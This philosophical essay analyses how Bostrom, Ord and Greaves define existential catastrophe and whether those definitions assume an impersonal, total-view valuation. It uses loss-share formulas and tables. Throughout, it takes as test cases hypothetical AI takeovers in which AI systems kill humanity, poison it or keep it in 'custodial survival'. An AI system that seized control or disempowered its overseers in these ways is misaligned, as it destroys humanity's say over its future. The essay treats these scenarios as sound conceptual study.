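# The impersonal theory of value in definitions of existential catastrophe as lost potential

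## What do Bostrom and Ord mean by existential catastrophe, and what makes a valuation impersonal?

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its long-term prospects. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the related term "existential risk" into use in 2002, and another Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord, brought the idea to more readers in 2020. Writers on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now use both terms for the worst possible outcomes.

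Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. Suppose that AI systems permanently take control of the world from humans. They might kill everyone, or they might leave eight billion people living comfortably but with no say over their governments, the economy or what becomes of the rest of the universe. The standard definitions can count both outcomes as existential catastrophes, because in both humanity may have lost nearly everything it could have become, even though most people would think of them as very different events.

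### The three definitions

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defined an existential risk as one that would, if things went badly, "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The part about potential came from a comparison with individual lives. Bostrom called a risk to one person "terminal" if it would kill that person or radically reduce their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. His examples were death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. As the prison example shows, a person can lose this potential while remaining healthy and well fed. An existential risk is a terminal risk to humankind as a whole.

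*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) contains the definition that most later authors quote. It counts a risk as existential if it threatens intelligent life from Earth with "premature extinction", or with the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for "desirable future development". The words "premature" and "desirable" are new. Bostrom, who added "premature" because everything dies out eventually, counts it as a success if humanity realises a reasonably large part of its potential before perishing in the heat death of the universe. "Desirable" has larger consequences, because applying it requires some view about what is worth wanting.

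Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, shortened the definition by describing an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Any risk of such an event is then an existential risk. Ord does not mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, regards the two later definitions as "essentially equivalent", and they differ mostly in emphasis.

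Ord's account can include the comfortable survivors, although some of the wording suggests otherwise. Ord names three ways to lose our potential: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers, and a permanent dystopia. *The Precipice* (2020) describes the dystopia as a civilisation "locked into a terrible form", which sounds unlike a comfortable life. But in passages that Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* brings together, Ord writes that merely locking in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe if our potential greatly exceeds it. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, who suffers nothing at the time but may still lose most of what adult life could have offered. The criterion is therefore the size of the loss, however comfortable the survivors are. Ord leaves the threshold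 vague, asking only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Ord also deliberately leaves open how exactly the set of possible futures determines our potential.

### Whose potential?

Bostrom and Ord both use "humanity" to mean something broader than the biological species. Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He says that if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, this need not be a catastrophe in any sense, and that permanently ruling out such changes might be one. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord explains that human beings matter to the definition because they are the only creatures we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, Ord's "humanity"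 includes them.

Read literally, Bostrom's wording implies that "humanity" has not gone extinct if a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) kills every one of us, because the superintelligence is itself intelligent and comes from Earth. Bostrom's own 2002 list, however, puts this case under extinction. On Ord's wording, whether humanity has gone extinct depends on whether the machines respond to moral reasons. Greaves notes that even if an AI without feelings takes over and all humans die, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided that the AI goes on to create large numbers of beings whose lives go well.

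So neither takeover is automatically a catastrophe, but each becomes one if the machines do little of value with what they have taken.

### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes by their relation to *technological maturity*. A civilisation is technologically mature when it has capabilities that bring its economic productivity and its power over the natural world "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". Such a civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, re-engineer human biology and build artificial minds. It would count as mature even if it did none of these things, as long as it could do them quickly if it chose.

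| Class | What happens | An AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | A superintelligence, told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a computer and kills everyone in the process |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | An AI of limited powers holds humanity back indefinitely |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the attainable value, and nobody can put it right | Machines without consciousness replace biological minds and run a rich civilisation that nobody is there to enjoy |
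| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | A flourishing mature civilisation entrusts its defence to an AI, which turns on it centuries afterwards |

The extinction and stagnation cases come from Bostrom's 2002 paper, and the unconscious machines come from his 2013 paper. The subsequent ruination case is an invented illustration, since Bostrom gives no AI example of it. He suggests that the main danger of such ruination might be hostile extraterrestrials or the operators of a simulation we live in, and he thinks the only thing we can do about it now is reach maturity in good order.

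How an AI takeover is classified depends partly on how capable the AI is. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that an AI that holds humanity back belongs under stagnation only if it is too limited to count as an advanced successor civilisation itself. The 2013 paper adds that a civilisation of superintelligent machines that could rapidly invent the missing technologies would already be technologically mature. So a takeover by a sufficiently powerful AI tends to fall under flawed realization, whether the AI kills everyone or keeps them in comfortable captivity.

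Flawed realization is also the category that depends most on values. Bostrom requires the flaw to be dismal, meaning that only a small part of the value otherwise achievable is realisable, and irremediable, meaning that it cannot feasibly be fixed later. Judging that a world realises only a small part of its possible value requires some way of adding up value, whereas one can check whether a species is extinct without a moral theory.

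### Impersonal and person-affecting valuation

An *axiology* is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. An "outcome" here means a whole history of the world, including everyone who ever lives in it, and the hard cases compare outcomes that contain different people. In *Population axiology*, Greaves surveys the main proposals. The simplest is the *total view*: one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. The value of an outcome with *N* people at an average well-being of *Q* is therefore *N* × *Q*. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the subject, gives the example of a hundred people at level 10 and two hundred at level 5. Both populations have a total of 1,000, so they are equally good on the total view.

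The total view is an *impersonal* valuation, meaning that it counts the well-being in an outcome whether or not the people who have it would otherwise have existed. If a happy child is born, the child's happiness is added to the sum just as extra happiness for the child's parents would be. Other impersonal views calculate value differently. Averagism uses well-being per person, while critical-level views subtract a fixed amount for each person, so a new life improves the world only if it is better than some threshold. Among impersonal views, the total view produces the very large numbers in this literature.

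On a *person-affecting* valuation, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Many philosophers who hold this view also think that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, since someone who never exists cannot be worse off. Together, these claims imply that we neither benefit people by creating them nor harm them by not creating them. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarised this attitude by saying that we are in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

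Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* describes two futures on which the two kinds of valuation differ. In both, the roughly eight billion people now alive all have wonderful lives.

- In the *Short Future*, some disaster wipes out humanity a century from now, soon after the present generation has lived out its days.
- In the *Good Future*, Earth supports ten billion people per century for another billion years. That is ten million centuries, and so 10<sup>17</sup> lives, all of them wonderful.

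On the total view, the Good Future is vastly better, because only about one in twelve million of the people who live in it are alive now. If only people alive now count, the two futures are equally good, because nobody now alive does better in one than in the other, and the Short Future cannot be worse for people who never exist in it.

Person-affecting views differ over future people who will exist whatever we do. Some give these people full weight, while the narrowest version counts only people alive now. From here on, "person-affecting view" means the narrowest version unless the text names another. Few people defend it as a complete moral theory, and Greaves explains why. Suppose we must choose between giving a future population blissful lives and giving a different future population of the same size hellish ones. If only present people count, neither choice is better, which is absurd.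 The narrow version is still useful for testing how much of a judgement about catastrophe still holds if later lives get no weight.

The valuations also differ on the two AI takeovers, this time in the opposite direction. The difference between being killed and living out a comfortable life is enormous for people alive now, but it can be almost negligible on the total view. Bostrom's most cautious estimate of what is at stake, which leaves out space travel and digital minds, is 10<sup>16</sup> human lives on Earth. If the survivors leave no descendants and the machines create nothing of value, letting everyone live saves eight billion comfortable lives, less than a millionth of that loss. If there are descendants, or if the machines themselves flourish, the total changes, possibly by a great deal.

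### Three separate questions

People who call an AI takeover an existential risk can easily confuse three questions: how likely the takeover is, whether it meets the definition, and how bad it would be.

Convergence Analysis complains that writers use "existential risk" both for the chance of a disaster and for the disaster itself. One published model of pandemics, for instance, gives each pandemic a probability "of causing an existential risk", which would strictly be a probability of a probability. Many people also say "existential" when they mean only extinction. Someone who hears a figure for existential risk from AI may take it as the chance of being killed, when the person who produced it also counted futures in which people live in comfortable captivity.

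Bostrom expects that most existential catastrophes would be bad all things considered, but says this is "not part of the definition". All premature extinctions count, including any that would be relatively benign on some theories of value. An existential catastrophe could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. Greaves adds that people disagree about how bad extinction would be. On the total view it would naturally be enormously bad, but the implications of person-affecting views are much less clear, and people who care far more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness may not think it bad at all. Greaves expects that even these people would regard some cases other than extinction, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover, as catastrophes.

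Two people could agree that a comfortable takeover has a one-in-ten chance of happening and that it meets Bostrom's definition, while one thinks it nearly as bad as everyone dying and the other thinks it a far smaller loss. More evidence about AI would not settle that disagreement, because it is about whose lives count. Differences over value may also lead people to disagree about whether this kind of takeover meets the definition, since it does so only if the world it leaves behind falls far short of what was possible, which is also a judgement about value.

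## Is the impersonal valuation part of the definition, or only of the case for caring about it?

If the impersonal valuation is part of Bostrom's definition, people who reject that valuation have reason to reject the definition too. If it is only part of the usual argument for caring about the events the definition covers, they can accept the definition and still disagree about how bad those events are.

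The main test case is *custodial survival*, in which AI systems permanently take control of the future from humans, who stay alive under the systems' control.

### Reasons to think it is built in

How serious a risk is, and even whether something is a risk, depends on a standard of evaluation, so Bostrom sets one out before he compares risks. He assumes that a person's life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that the value of a life of a given quality and length does not depend on when it takes place or on "whether it already exists or is yet to be brought into existence". That last assumption is the impersonal valuation almost word for word, and together the assumptions amount to a simple version of the total view. Bostrom notes that one could relax them, but he builds his framework on the simplest case.

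He then charts risks by severity and scope. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. Scope runs from a single person, through the whole human population, to "pan-generational", meaning all or almost all future generations. Existential risks are both crushing and pan-generational. A disaster that ruined the lives of everyone now alive, but from which later generations fully recovered, would therefore not count as existential. For someone who gives later generations no weight, few things could be worse than this disaster, so the definition would be wrong to exclude it.

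Custodial survival fits the chart only if we rely partly on the same valuation. A crushing event, in Bostrom's sense, causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, and comfortable captives suffer neither if we compare their lives with those of people today. Yet Bostrom writes that all his classes of existential catastrophe involve crushing on a pan-generational scale. Comfortable captivity fits that description only if we compare the captives' lives with much better lives that people could have had, or if we also count people who would have lived and never will.

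The words "potential" and "desirable" raise a similar problem, because judging how much desirable potential is left requires a view of what is desirable. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, called Bostrom's 2002 definition "thoroughly normative" for this reason. A transhumanist may think humanity fulfils its potential by becoming posthuman, while a primitivist may think it does so by returning to hunting and gathering. Torres argued that no fact about the world settles who is right. According to *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, the original approach to existential risk rests on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions). On this account, the field's founders described the good future in terms of utilitarian value and then called failure to realise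 that value an existential catastrophe.

That fairly describes the framework Bostrom uses to compare risks. It is less clearly true of his definition, which comes earlier in the same paper and mentions none of these assumptions. Torres's examples show that the definition needs some standard of value, but not that this standard must be the total view.

### Reasons to think it is not

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) define existential catastrophe in terms of value, by which they mean "whatever it is we care about and want in the world". They think "desirable" plays the same role in Bostrom's definition. On this reading, the definition leaves the theory of value open, and people supply their own. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that whether a scenario counts as an existential catastrophe then depends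 on one's moral theory, or on the correct one.

Ord's book also leaves open exactly how to measure humanity's potential. A note to the book considers defining it as the value of the best future still open to us, or as the value we could expect if humanity followed the best possible policy. The open question is how to get from many possible futures to a single measure of potential, which is separate from the question of whose lives make a future valuable.

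Bostrom's own disclaimers are stronger evidence. He says that existential catastrophes need not be bad all things considered, and that it is "on no account a conceptual truth" that they are bad. This is easy to accept for extinction, which one can define without mentioning value, but harder to accept for flawed realization. A world that realizes only a small part of the value it could have had is a loss on whatever scale one used to classify it, even if that loss prevented a greater one.

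Bostrom also gives reasons for concern that do not involve adding up unborn lives. The philosopher Robert Adams thinks we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity, which he sees as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the hope for a more just society and our interest in our grandchildren's lives. An existential catastrophe would also frustrate many strong preferences. A majority of the world's population might favour reducing the risk after reasonable deliberation, even if future people had no say. And we may have a duty to our ancestors to pass on what they left us.

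These are reasons to resist custodial survival as well. Captives with no power over their rulers can no longer work towards a more just society, and many people would hate the thought of leaving everything their ancestors built to machines. But none of these reasons implies that custodial survival is nearly as bad as extinction. Extinction would end Adams's project altogether, whereas captives could still raise children, make music and perhaps do science. Extinction would also frustrate almost everyone's preference to go on living. Bostrom accepts that moral theories may differ substantially on how bad an existential catastrophe would be. He mentions the philosopher James Lenman, who has argued that it largely does not matter when humanity dies out, so long as this does not happen too soon.

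People can care about existential catastrophe without accepting the impersonal valuation, but they need a further reason to treat custodial survival and extinction as comparable losses.

### Where the value judgement matters

Bostrom says that we can identify human extinction and permanent stagnation by purely descriptive criteria, while flawed realization and subsequent ruination are normative. He compares the resulting concept to democracy. We can tell that a black hole is not a democracy without taking a stand on values, but we cannot settle some other cases that way.

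Suppose that an AI of limited powers keeps humans comfortable but permanently blocks all further progress. We can call this permanent stagnation without a theory of value. Now suppose that a much more powerful AI keeps humans just as comfortable, but reaches technological maturity and takes the rest of the universe for itself. This outcome falls under flawed realization, and it is an existential catastrophe only if the resulting world contains only a small part of the value it could have had.

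Even if the captives lived identical lives in both cases, someone who counts only existing people would have to call the limited AI's rule an existential catastrophe, but could deny that the powerful AI's rule was one. This odd result suggests that the descriptive classes are less neutral than they look. Bostrom includes permanent stagnation because a mature civilisation could produce things of great value, "such as astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives". Choosing technological maturity as the test for stagnation therefore involves a value judgement, even though the test itself does not.

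Some flawed futures are easy to classify, such as Bostrom's example of a small population that scrapes a miserable living in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers go unused. Comfortable captives are a harder case because they are not miserable. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, say that an existential catastrophe has occurred if a misaligned AI disempowers humanity and creates a future of near-zero value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as we have conserved giant pandas. The near-zero value condition is essential because someone who counts only people alive now may deny that a future with comfortable captives meets it.

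People who are unsure which valuation is right may still have reason to avoid custodial survival. Bostrom suggests that we can call a situation an existential risk if we know what will happen and reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, even if it would not actually be bad. By that rule, someone who gives the impersonal valuation a decent chance of being right could treat custodial survival as an existential risk. Bostrom also argues that we should keep our options open while we work out what is valuable. Captives might work this out but be unable to act on it.

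Greaves notes that a definition can leave room for disagreement about values in two ways. People might agree about which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are, or they might agree that existential catastrophes are very bad but disagree about which events qualify. Greaves finds neither arrangement clearly better. Bostrom's classes combine them. People can identify extinction and stagnation as existential catastrophes without a theory of value, and need one only to judge how bad they would be. For flawed realization, they need the theory to decide whether an existential catastrophe has happened. The wording doesn't require that theory to be impersonal, but it is hard to count comfortable custodial survival under a powerful AI as an existential catastrophe without giving great weight to lives that never begin, or to some other good that captivity would destroy.

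### Four premises behind the comparison with extinction

Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people believe the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit believed the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and could last another billion years. In custodial survival, the reverse of the 99% war, nobody need die but most of the future may be lost.

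To see this as a loss comparable to extinction, one needs four premises:

- Unborn lives count as much as existing ones.
- Value adds up, so that twice as many equally good lives are twice as good.
- The future that humanity could otherwise reach is vast.
- The right measure of a loss is the share of the attainable value that it removes.

One also has to assume that the AI systems do little of value with what they take.

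Bostrom's figures show how the premises work together. He supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people could live on it at any one time, which gives 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or about 10<sup>16</sup> lives. If humans settle the reachable universe, his lower bound is 10<sup>34</sup> life-years. So even if the AI systems keep Earth as a comfortable reserve for a billion years, the people in it get only 10<sup>18</sup> of the 10<sup>34</sup> life-years, a share of 10<sup>−16</sup>. Doubts about space travel make little difference, because even with a one-in-a-million chance of settling the universe, the expected total would be about 10<sup>28</sup> life-years, and the reserve would preserve one ten-billionth of it.

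The *loss share* of an event is the expected value it destroys, divided by the expected value that immediate painless extinction would destroy. A loss share of 0 means that the event destroys no expected value, and 1 means that it is as bad as extinction. The table gives loss shares for the reserve on Earth and for a harsher arrangement, in which the AI systems treat everyone now alive well but allow no more children. The loss shares rest on two assumptions: captives live as well as they otherwise would have, and people alive now have forty years left on average, or about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> life-years in total.

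| Assumptions | Reserve on Earth for a billion years | No more children |
|---|---|---|
| All four premises | Almost exactly 1 | Almost exactly 1 |
| Only people alive now count | About 0 | About 0 |
| Value levels off as the population grows | About 0.09 | Almost exactly 1 |
| Humans would never have left Earth | About 0 | Almost exactly 1 |

If only people alive now count, extinction destroys nearly everything and custodial survival destroys much less. The captives lose their say over the future and, as Bostrom's remarks on potentially unlimited lifespans imply, perhaps the chance of extremely long lives. But even if each unborn life gets only a millionth of the weight of an existing one, the future is still worth 10<sup>28</sup> weighted life-years, against 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> for everyone now alive. Under the ban on children, the loss share falls to one half only if the weight of an unborn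 life is about 3 × 10<sup>−23</sup>. People who give the unborn any ordinary weight and accept the other premises will therefore side with the total view on this comparison.

MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy and free people at any time, living at peace on a restored Earth or beyond it. They report that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no future is so good that they would trade a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This suggests that value might approach an upper limit as the number of good lives grows. The table illustrates such a limit with an invented formula, in which the value of *x* life-years is *x* / (*x* + 10<sup>17</sup>). Under this formula, the reserve on Earth has about 91% of the maximum value, so its loss share is 0.09.

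MacAskill and Assadi doubt that an upper limit on value is ultimately plausible. Under such a limit, the best action today would depend on how well ancient societies or distant alien civilisations fared, which they consider absurd. The limit might also make less difference in practice than it seems to. If the universe already contains an enormous alien population, everything humans do changes the total only slightly, and over such a small range the value curve is almost a straight line. The loss share of the reserve would then return to nearly 1.

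If humans would have stayed on Earth anyway, keeping them in a reserve there doesn't reduce their life-years. The loss is then in quality of life, so if captivity makes each life half as good, the loss share is one half. But if the AI systems allow no more children, nearly all the life-years are lost even in this smaller future, because everyone now alive has only about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> of the 10<sup>18</sup> life-years that Earth could support. How many generations the AI systems allow can therefore matter more than whether humans would have reached the stars.

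**Shares.** Without this premise, the same figures look different. The reserve would contain more than a million times as many lives as there are people today, all of them comfortable. Extinction would be worse by 10<sup>16</sup> good lives, an immense difference even though it is a negligible fraction of 10<sup>34</sup> life-years. Someone who asks whether a future is good enough, rather than what fraction of the best future it amounts to, might not regard the reserve as a catastrophe. The total view implies that extinction is worse than the reserve, and by how much, but not that we should treat the two as roughly equal because the difference is a small share of something much larger.

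### Greaves's survey of definitions

Greaves tries to say more precisely what is lost in an existential catastrophe. The simplest definition limits the term to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. This definition is clear, but it excludes custodial survival and cases such as a permanent collapse to subsistence living or a totalitarian regime that never falls.

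Another option is to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves takes this value to be the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The difficulty is that whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe then depends on what actually happens afterwards. If an AI takeover looks permanent but collapses after fifty years, it may never have been an existential catastrophe. Helping a stranger across the road might change which people are born later, and one of those people might become a permanent dictator. Helping the stranger would then have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks this is arguably a little strange, but that it might simply be the right result.

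One could avoid this by counting only harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths are part of a tsunami. Greaves rejects this restriction because most of the loss in an existential catastrophe is spread over the whole future that follows. The choice of valuation affects her argument, because someone who counts only people alive now could reply that, in a sudden extinction, the deaths are nearly all of the loss.

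Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. Their example is a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. It is unclear whether this is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Excluding it seems wrong, because we have the same reasons to avoid it as other existential catastrophes. But including it is odd if humanity later escapes, because then the loss was not permanent. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe because most of the expected value is lost. If the remaining hope of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe.

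Bostrom and Ord both write of "potential" instead, and Greaves considers three things the word might mean:

- **The value of the best future that is still possible.** Greaves objects that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together. A regime that humanity has a 1% chance of overthrowing would also leave this kind of potential intact, although Greaves thinks that such a regime should count as an existential catastrophe.
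- **Expected value.** This gives the right answer about the regime, because the takeover moves most of the probability from very good futures to very bad ones.
- **Expected value if humanity follows the best possible course of action.** Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are catastrophes precisely because we do not expect humanity to do so. If we assume that everyone behaves ideally, we assume away the permanent dictatorship.

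The objection to the last reading seems weaker for an AI takeover than for a human dictatorship. If the AI systems are not part of "humanity", the captive humans might stay captive even if they behaved ideally, so their potential would still be low. But if the AI systems respond to moral reasons, they belong to Ord's "humanity", and assuming ideal behaviour would remove the problem, as it does for a dictatorship.

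Greaves concludes that potential, on the best way of understanding it, is equivalent to expected value, and that it would be less confusing to use expected value directly. Her preferred test for whether an event is an existential catastrophe is the following inequality, in slightly simplified notation:

*E*[*V*, *p*] − *E*[*V*, *p*<sub>C</sub>] > *α* × (*E*[*V*, *p*] − *E*[*V*, *p*<sub>X</sub>])

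- *V* is the value of each possible way the world could go.
- *p* is a set of probabilities for those possibilities, namely the ones that a particular evaluator's evidence supports at a particular time.
- *E*[*V*, *p*] is the expected value of *V* according to *p*.
- *C* is the event in question, and *p*<sub>C</sub> is what the probabilities become when we suppose that *C* happens.
- *X* is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, and *p*<sub>X</sub> is what the probabilities become when we suppose that *X* happens.
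- *α* is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks that 50% would also be reasonable.

The left-hand side is the expected loss from the event, and the bracket on the right is the expected loss from extinction. The loss share is the first divided by the second, and an event passes the test if its loss share is greater than *α*. Suppose that we currently expect a value of 100 and that extinction would leave 0. If custodial survival would leave 3, its loss share is 97%, so it passes whether *α* is 50% or 90%. If it would leave 40, because the captives or the machines have good lives, its loss share is 60%, so it is an existential catastrophe with *α* at 50% but not at 90%.

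The phrase "when we suppose that *C* happens" can mean either updating on the evidence that *C* happened or asking what *C* would cause. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has used AI to make its rule permanent, and a population that hopes to overthrow it until they discover that its rule is permanent. If we update our probabilities on this discovery in the usual way, expected value falls sharply, so the discovery itself looks like an existential catastrophe. Greaves would prefer to say that the catastrophe happened earlier, when the regime took over. She therefore uses counterfactual imaging, a method in which we ask what the event would cause. The discovery does not cause the regime to be permanent. If the regime had been vulnerable, such a discovery would have been a false alarm, and the prospects of escape would have remained. The same reasoning applies to a hidden AI takeover that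 people notice only years later.

Greaves's final wording also requires the loss to be permanent. She adds this to exclude a case where a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century and life then returns to normal. This could reduce expected value as much as extinction would, but the realistic cases that worry people involve losses across the whole future.

### Extinction as the benchmark

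The inequality does not depend on a particular theory of value, since *V* could represent any theory that assigns numbers to outcomes. But it measures every other loss against extinction. Greaves acknowledges that such definitions pick out very bad events only if premature extinction would be enormously bad, and she assumes for simplicity that it would be.

Suppose instead that someone thinks extinction would be only slightly bad, because it would prevent nearly as much suffering as happiness. The bracket on the right is then small, and the loss from an ordinary misfortune could exceed 90% of it. If extinction would be neutral, the right-hand side is zero, and any event that makes the future even slightly worse in expectation passes the test. If extinction would be an improvement, the right-hand side is negative, and even an event that makes no difference passes.

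Those who count only people alive now do not have quite this problem. Immediate extinction would deprive eight billion people of the rest of their lives, an enormous loss by everyday standards but tiny next to 10<sup>34</sup> life-years. The inequality still works for them, but it picks out a different set of events.

Greaves leaves open how to define existential catastrophe if premature extinction would not be enormously bad. She expects that the definition would need another benchmark, and that the choice of benchmark would depend on why extinction is not so bad. If the reason is the harm humans do to animals, for example, she suggests counting only the intrinsic value of the human lives that extinction would take away.

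## What would count as a catastrophe if only existing people's interests mattered?

People who care only about those alive today would certainly call an AI takeover a catastrophe if it killed eight billion people. Custodial survival is harder for them to judge. It is not a catastrophe if measured by deaths, but it may be one if measured by how much of their future people lose. Whether it is depends largely on how long they would have lived without the takeover.

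### Counting deaths

On the simplest person-affecting definition, a catastrophe is an event that kills most of the people now alive. If "most" means more than 90%, to match the stricter of the two thresholds Greaves suggests, extinction qualifies, and so does Parfit's war that kills 99% of people, even if civilisation soon recovers. Custodial survival never qualifies, because the captives stay alive.

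This definition has the advantage of not requiring a theory of value. But a count of deaths needs a time limit, since everyone alive will die eventually. Suppose that AI systems release a poison that has no effect for three years and then kills everyone. A count that stops after one year would exclude these deaths, even though people who could have lived another forty years would lose thirty-seven of them.

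Some deaths also deprive people of more years of life than others. Imagine that half the world's people have seventy years left and the other half have ten. Killing either half would cause the same number of deaths, but killing the younger half would eliminate seven-eighths of the remaining years of life rather than one-eighth. A death count also leaves out how well the survivors live, so it would be zero even if AI systems tortured everyone but let nobody die.

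### Counting lost prospects

We can avoid these problems by defining a catastrophe in terms of prospects, as an event that deprives existing people of most of the well-being they could have expected. This definition follows from Greaves's test if we use a person-affecting measure of value. An event passes that test if it destroys at least a large fraction of the expected value that immediate painless extinction would destroy.

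Let value be the total well-being that people alive now will have from now on. People born later add nothing to this total, and past well-being can be left out because no event will change it. Call the expected total *B* if the event does not happen and *K* if it does. Immediate extinction would leave existing people with no further well-being, so it would destroy all of *B*. The loss share is therefore:

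(*B* − *K*) / (*B* − 0) = 1 − *K* / *B*

If only existing people's interests mattered, the severity of an event would be the fraction of their expected well-being that they lose. With a threshold of 90%, an event would be a catastrophe if it left them with less than a tenth of the well-being they could have expected.

Suppose that people expect forty more years on average, all equally good. If they get the same forty years under AI control, *K* equals *B* and the loss share is 0. Custodial survival is then not a catastrophe, even if the AI systems take the rest of the universe for themselves. A war that kills 99% of people and leaves the survivors' prospects unchanged has a loss share of 99%. Killing the last 1% as well, which Parfit thought mattered so much, would add only one percentage point.

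Adding everyone's prospects together can give implausible results, however. Suppose an event kills 95% of people and lets each survivor live another 1,400 years. The average remaining life rises from 40 years to 70, so the formula treats the event as a large gain. Counting deaths would instead make it a catastrophe, as most people would expect. Another option, which still uses prospects, is to calculate each person's loss share separately and call the event a catastrophe if most people lose more than 90%. That version gets this case right, as well as the poison and torture cases, and it gives the same answer as the pooled version when everyone has the same prospects.

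### The baseline

The verdict on custodial survival changes if people could otherwise have lived much longer. Suppose that without a takeover everyone has an even chance of living another 1,400 years or another 40, figures from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The baseline is then an average of 720 years. Captives who live only another 40 years lose 680 years, or 94% of the baseline, so custodial survival is a catastrophe. If the AI systems instead let their captives live another 1,400 years, the captives gain 680 years.

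| Event | Share of people it kills | Loss share, baseline of 40 years | Loss share, baseline of 720 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate extinction | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| War that kills 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Poison that kills everyone after three years | 100%, but not at once | 92.5% | 99.6% |
| Custody with 40 good years | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Custody with 1,400 good years | 0% | None (a gain) | None (a gain) |
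| 95% die and the rest live 1,400 years | 95% | None (a gain) | 90% |

The captives with 40 good years live the same lives under both baselines, and only what they have missed differs. So two people who agree that only existing people count can still disagree about whether custodial survival is a catastrophe if one expects medicine to stop ageing and the other does not.

The chance of a long life need not be as high as one half. If the alternative is 40 years, a 27% chance of 1,400 years brings the loss share of 40-year custody above a 90% threshold, and a 3% chance brings it above a 50% threshold.

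The right baseline future is less obvious. Humans might avoid a takeover because they never build AI systems capable of one, or because they build such systems safely. In the first case, people might live only another 40 years, so they would lose nothing from custody on the same terms. In the second, the AI systems might help to cure ageing. If everyone would then live 1,400 years, the loss share is 97%. The even chance in the example could represent uncertainty about which of these would have happened. But someone deciding whether to ban advanced AI and someone deciding how to make it safer would compare the same takeover with different alternatives, and may reasonably reach different verdicts on it.

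Greaves's formula also has a complication: it measures losses from what we expect now, which already includes the chance that the event will happen. Greaves describes two possible futures, one much better than the other and both much better than extinction. The arrival of the worse one can count as an existential catastrophe if both are reasonably likely, but not if the worse one is already almost certain, because its arrival then changes expected value very little.

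The same thing happens with custody. Suppose that people would get 40 years with a takeover and 720 without one. If a takeover has a 10% chance, people currently expect 652 years, and custody would take away 94% of that. If it has a 50% chance, they expect only 380 years, and custody would take away 89%. With the threshold for a catastrophe set at a 90% loss, custody would stop counting as one once its probability passed about 47%. It seems wrong that a takeover should stop being a catastrophe merely because it has become likely, so it is better to measure the loss against what people could expect without a takeover.

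### How long could existing people live?

Bostrom argued in 2013 that very long lives make the far future matter even on a person-affecting view. At technological maturity, minds that run on computers could live indefinitely, and so could people with bodies if technology could repair any damage. The amount of life they had would be proportional to the physical resources they controlled. So even someone with a person-affecting view should judge whether a mature civilisation is a flawed realization mainly by its prospects over the rest of the universe's lifetime, and much less by how well people live just after maturity.

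This could make comfortable captivity on Earth an enormous loss. If existing people could have used the resources of other stars to extend their lives, confining them to one planet might destroy nearly all their prospects, much as the total view implies. But Bostrom's argument applies to people alive when technology matures, and it gives no reason to think that people alive today will be among them. It also doesn't imply that people would live longer in freedom than in captivity, since the AI systems might share some of their resources with their captives.

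How much the argument matters for people alive today therefore depends on their chances of living far longer than people do now. Gustafsson and Kosonen try to work this out in *Prudential Longtermism*. Prudential longtermism holds for a person if our acts affect that person's expected well-being mainly through effects in the far future. The usual argument for longtermism relies instead on the vast number of people who might one day live.

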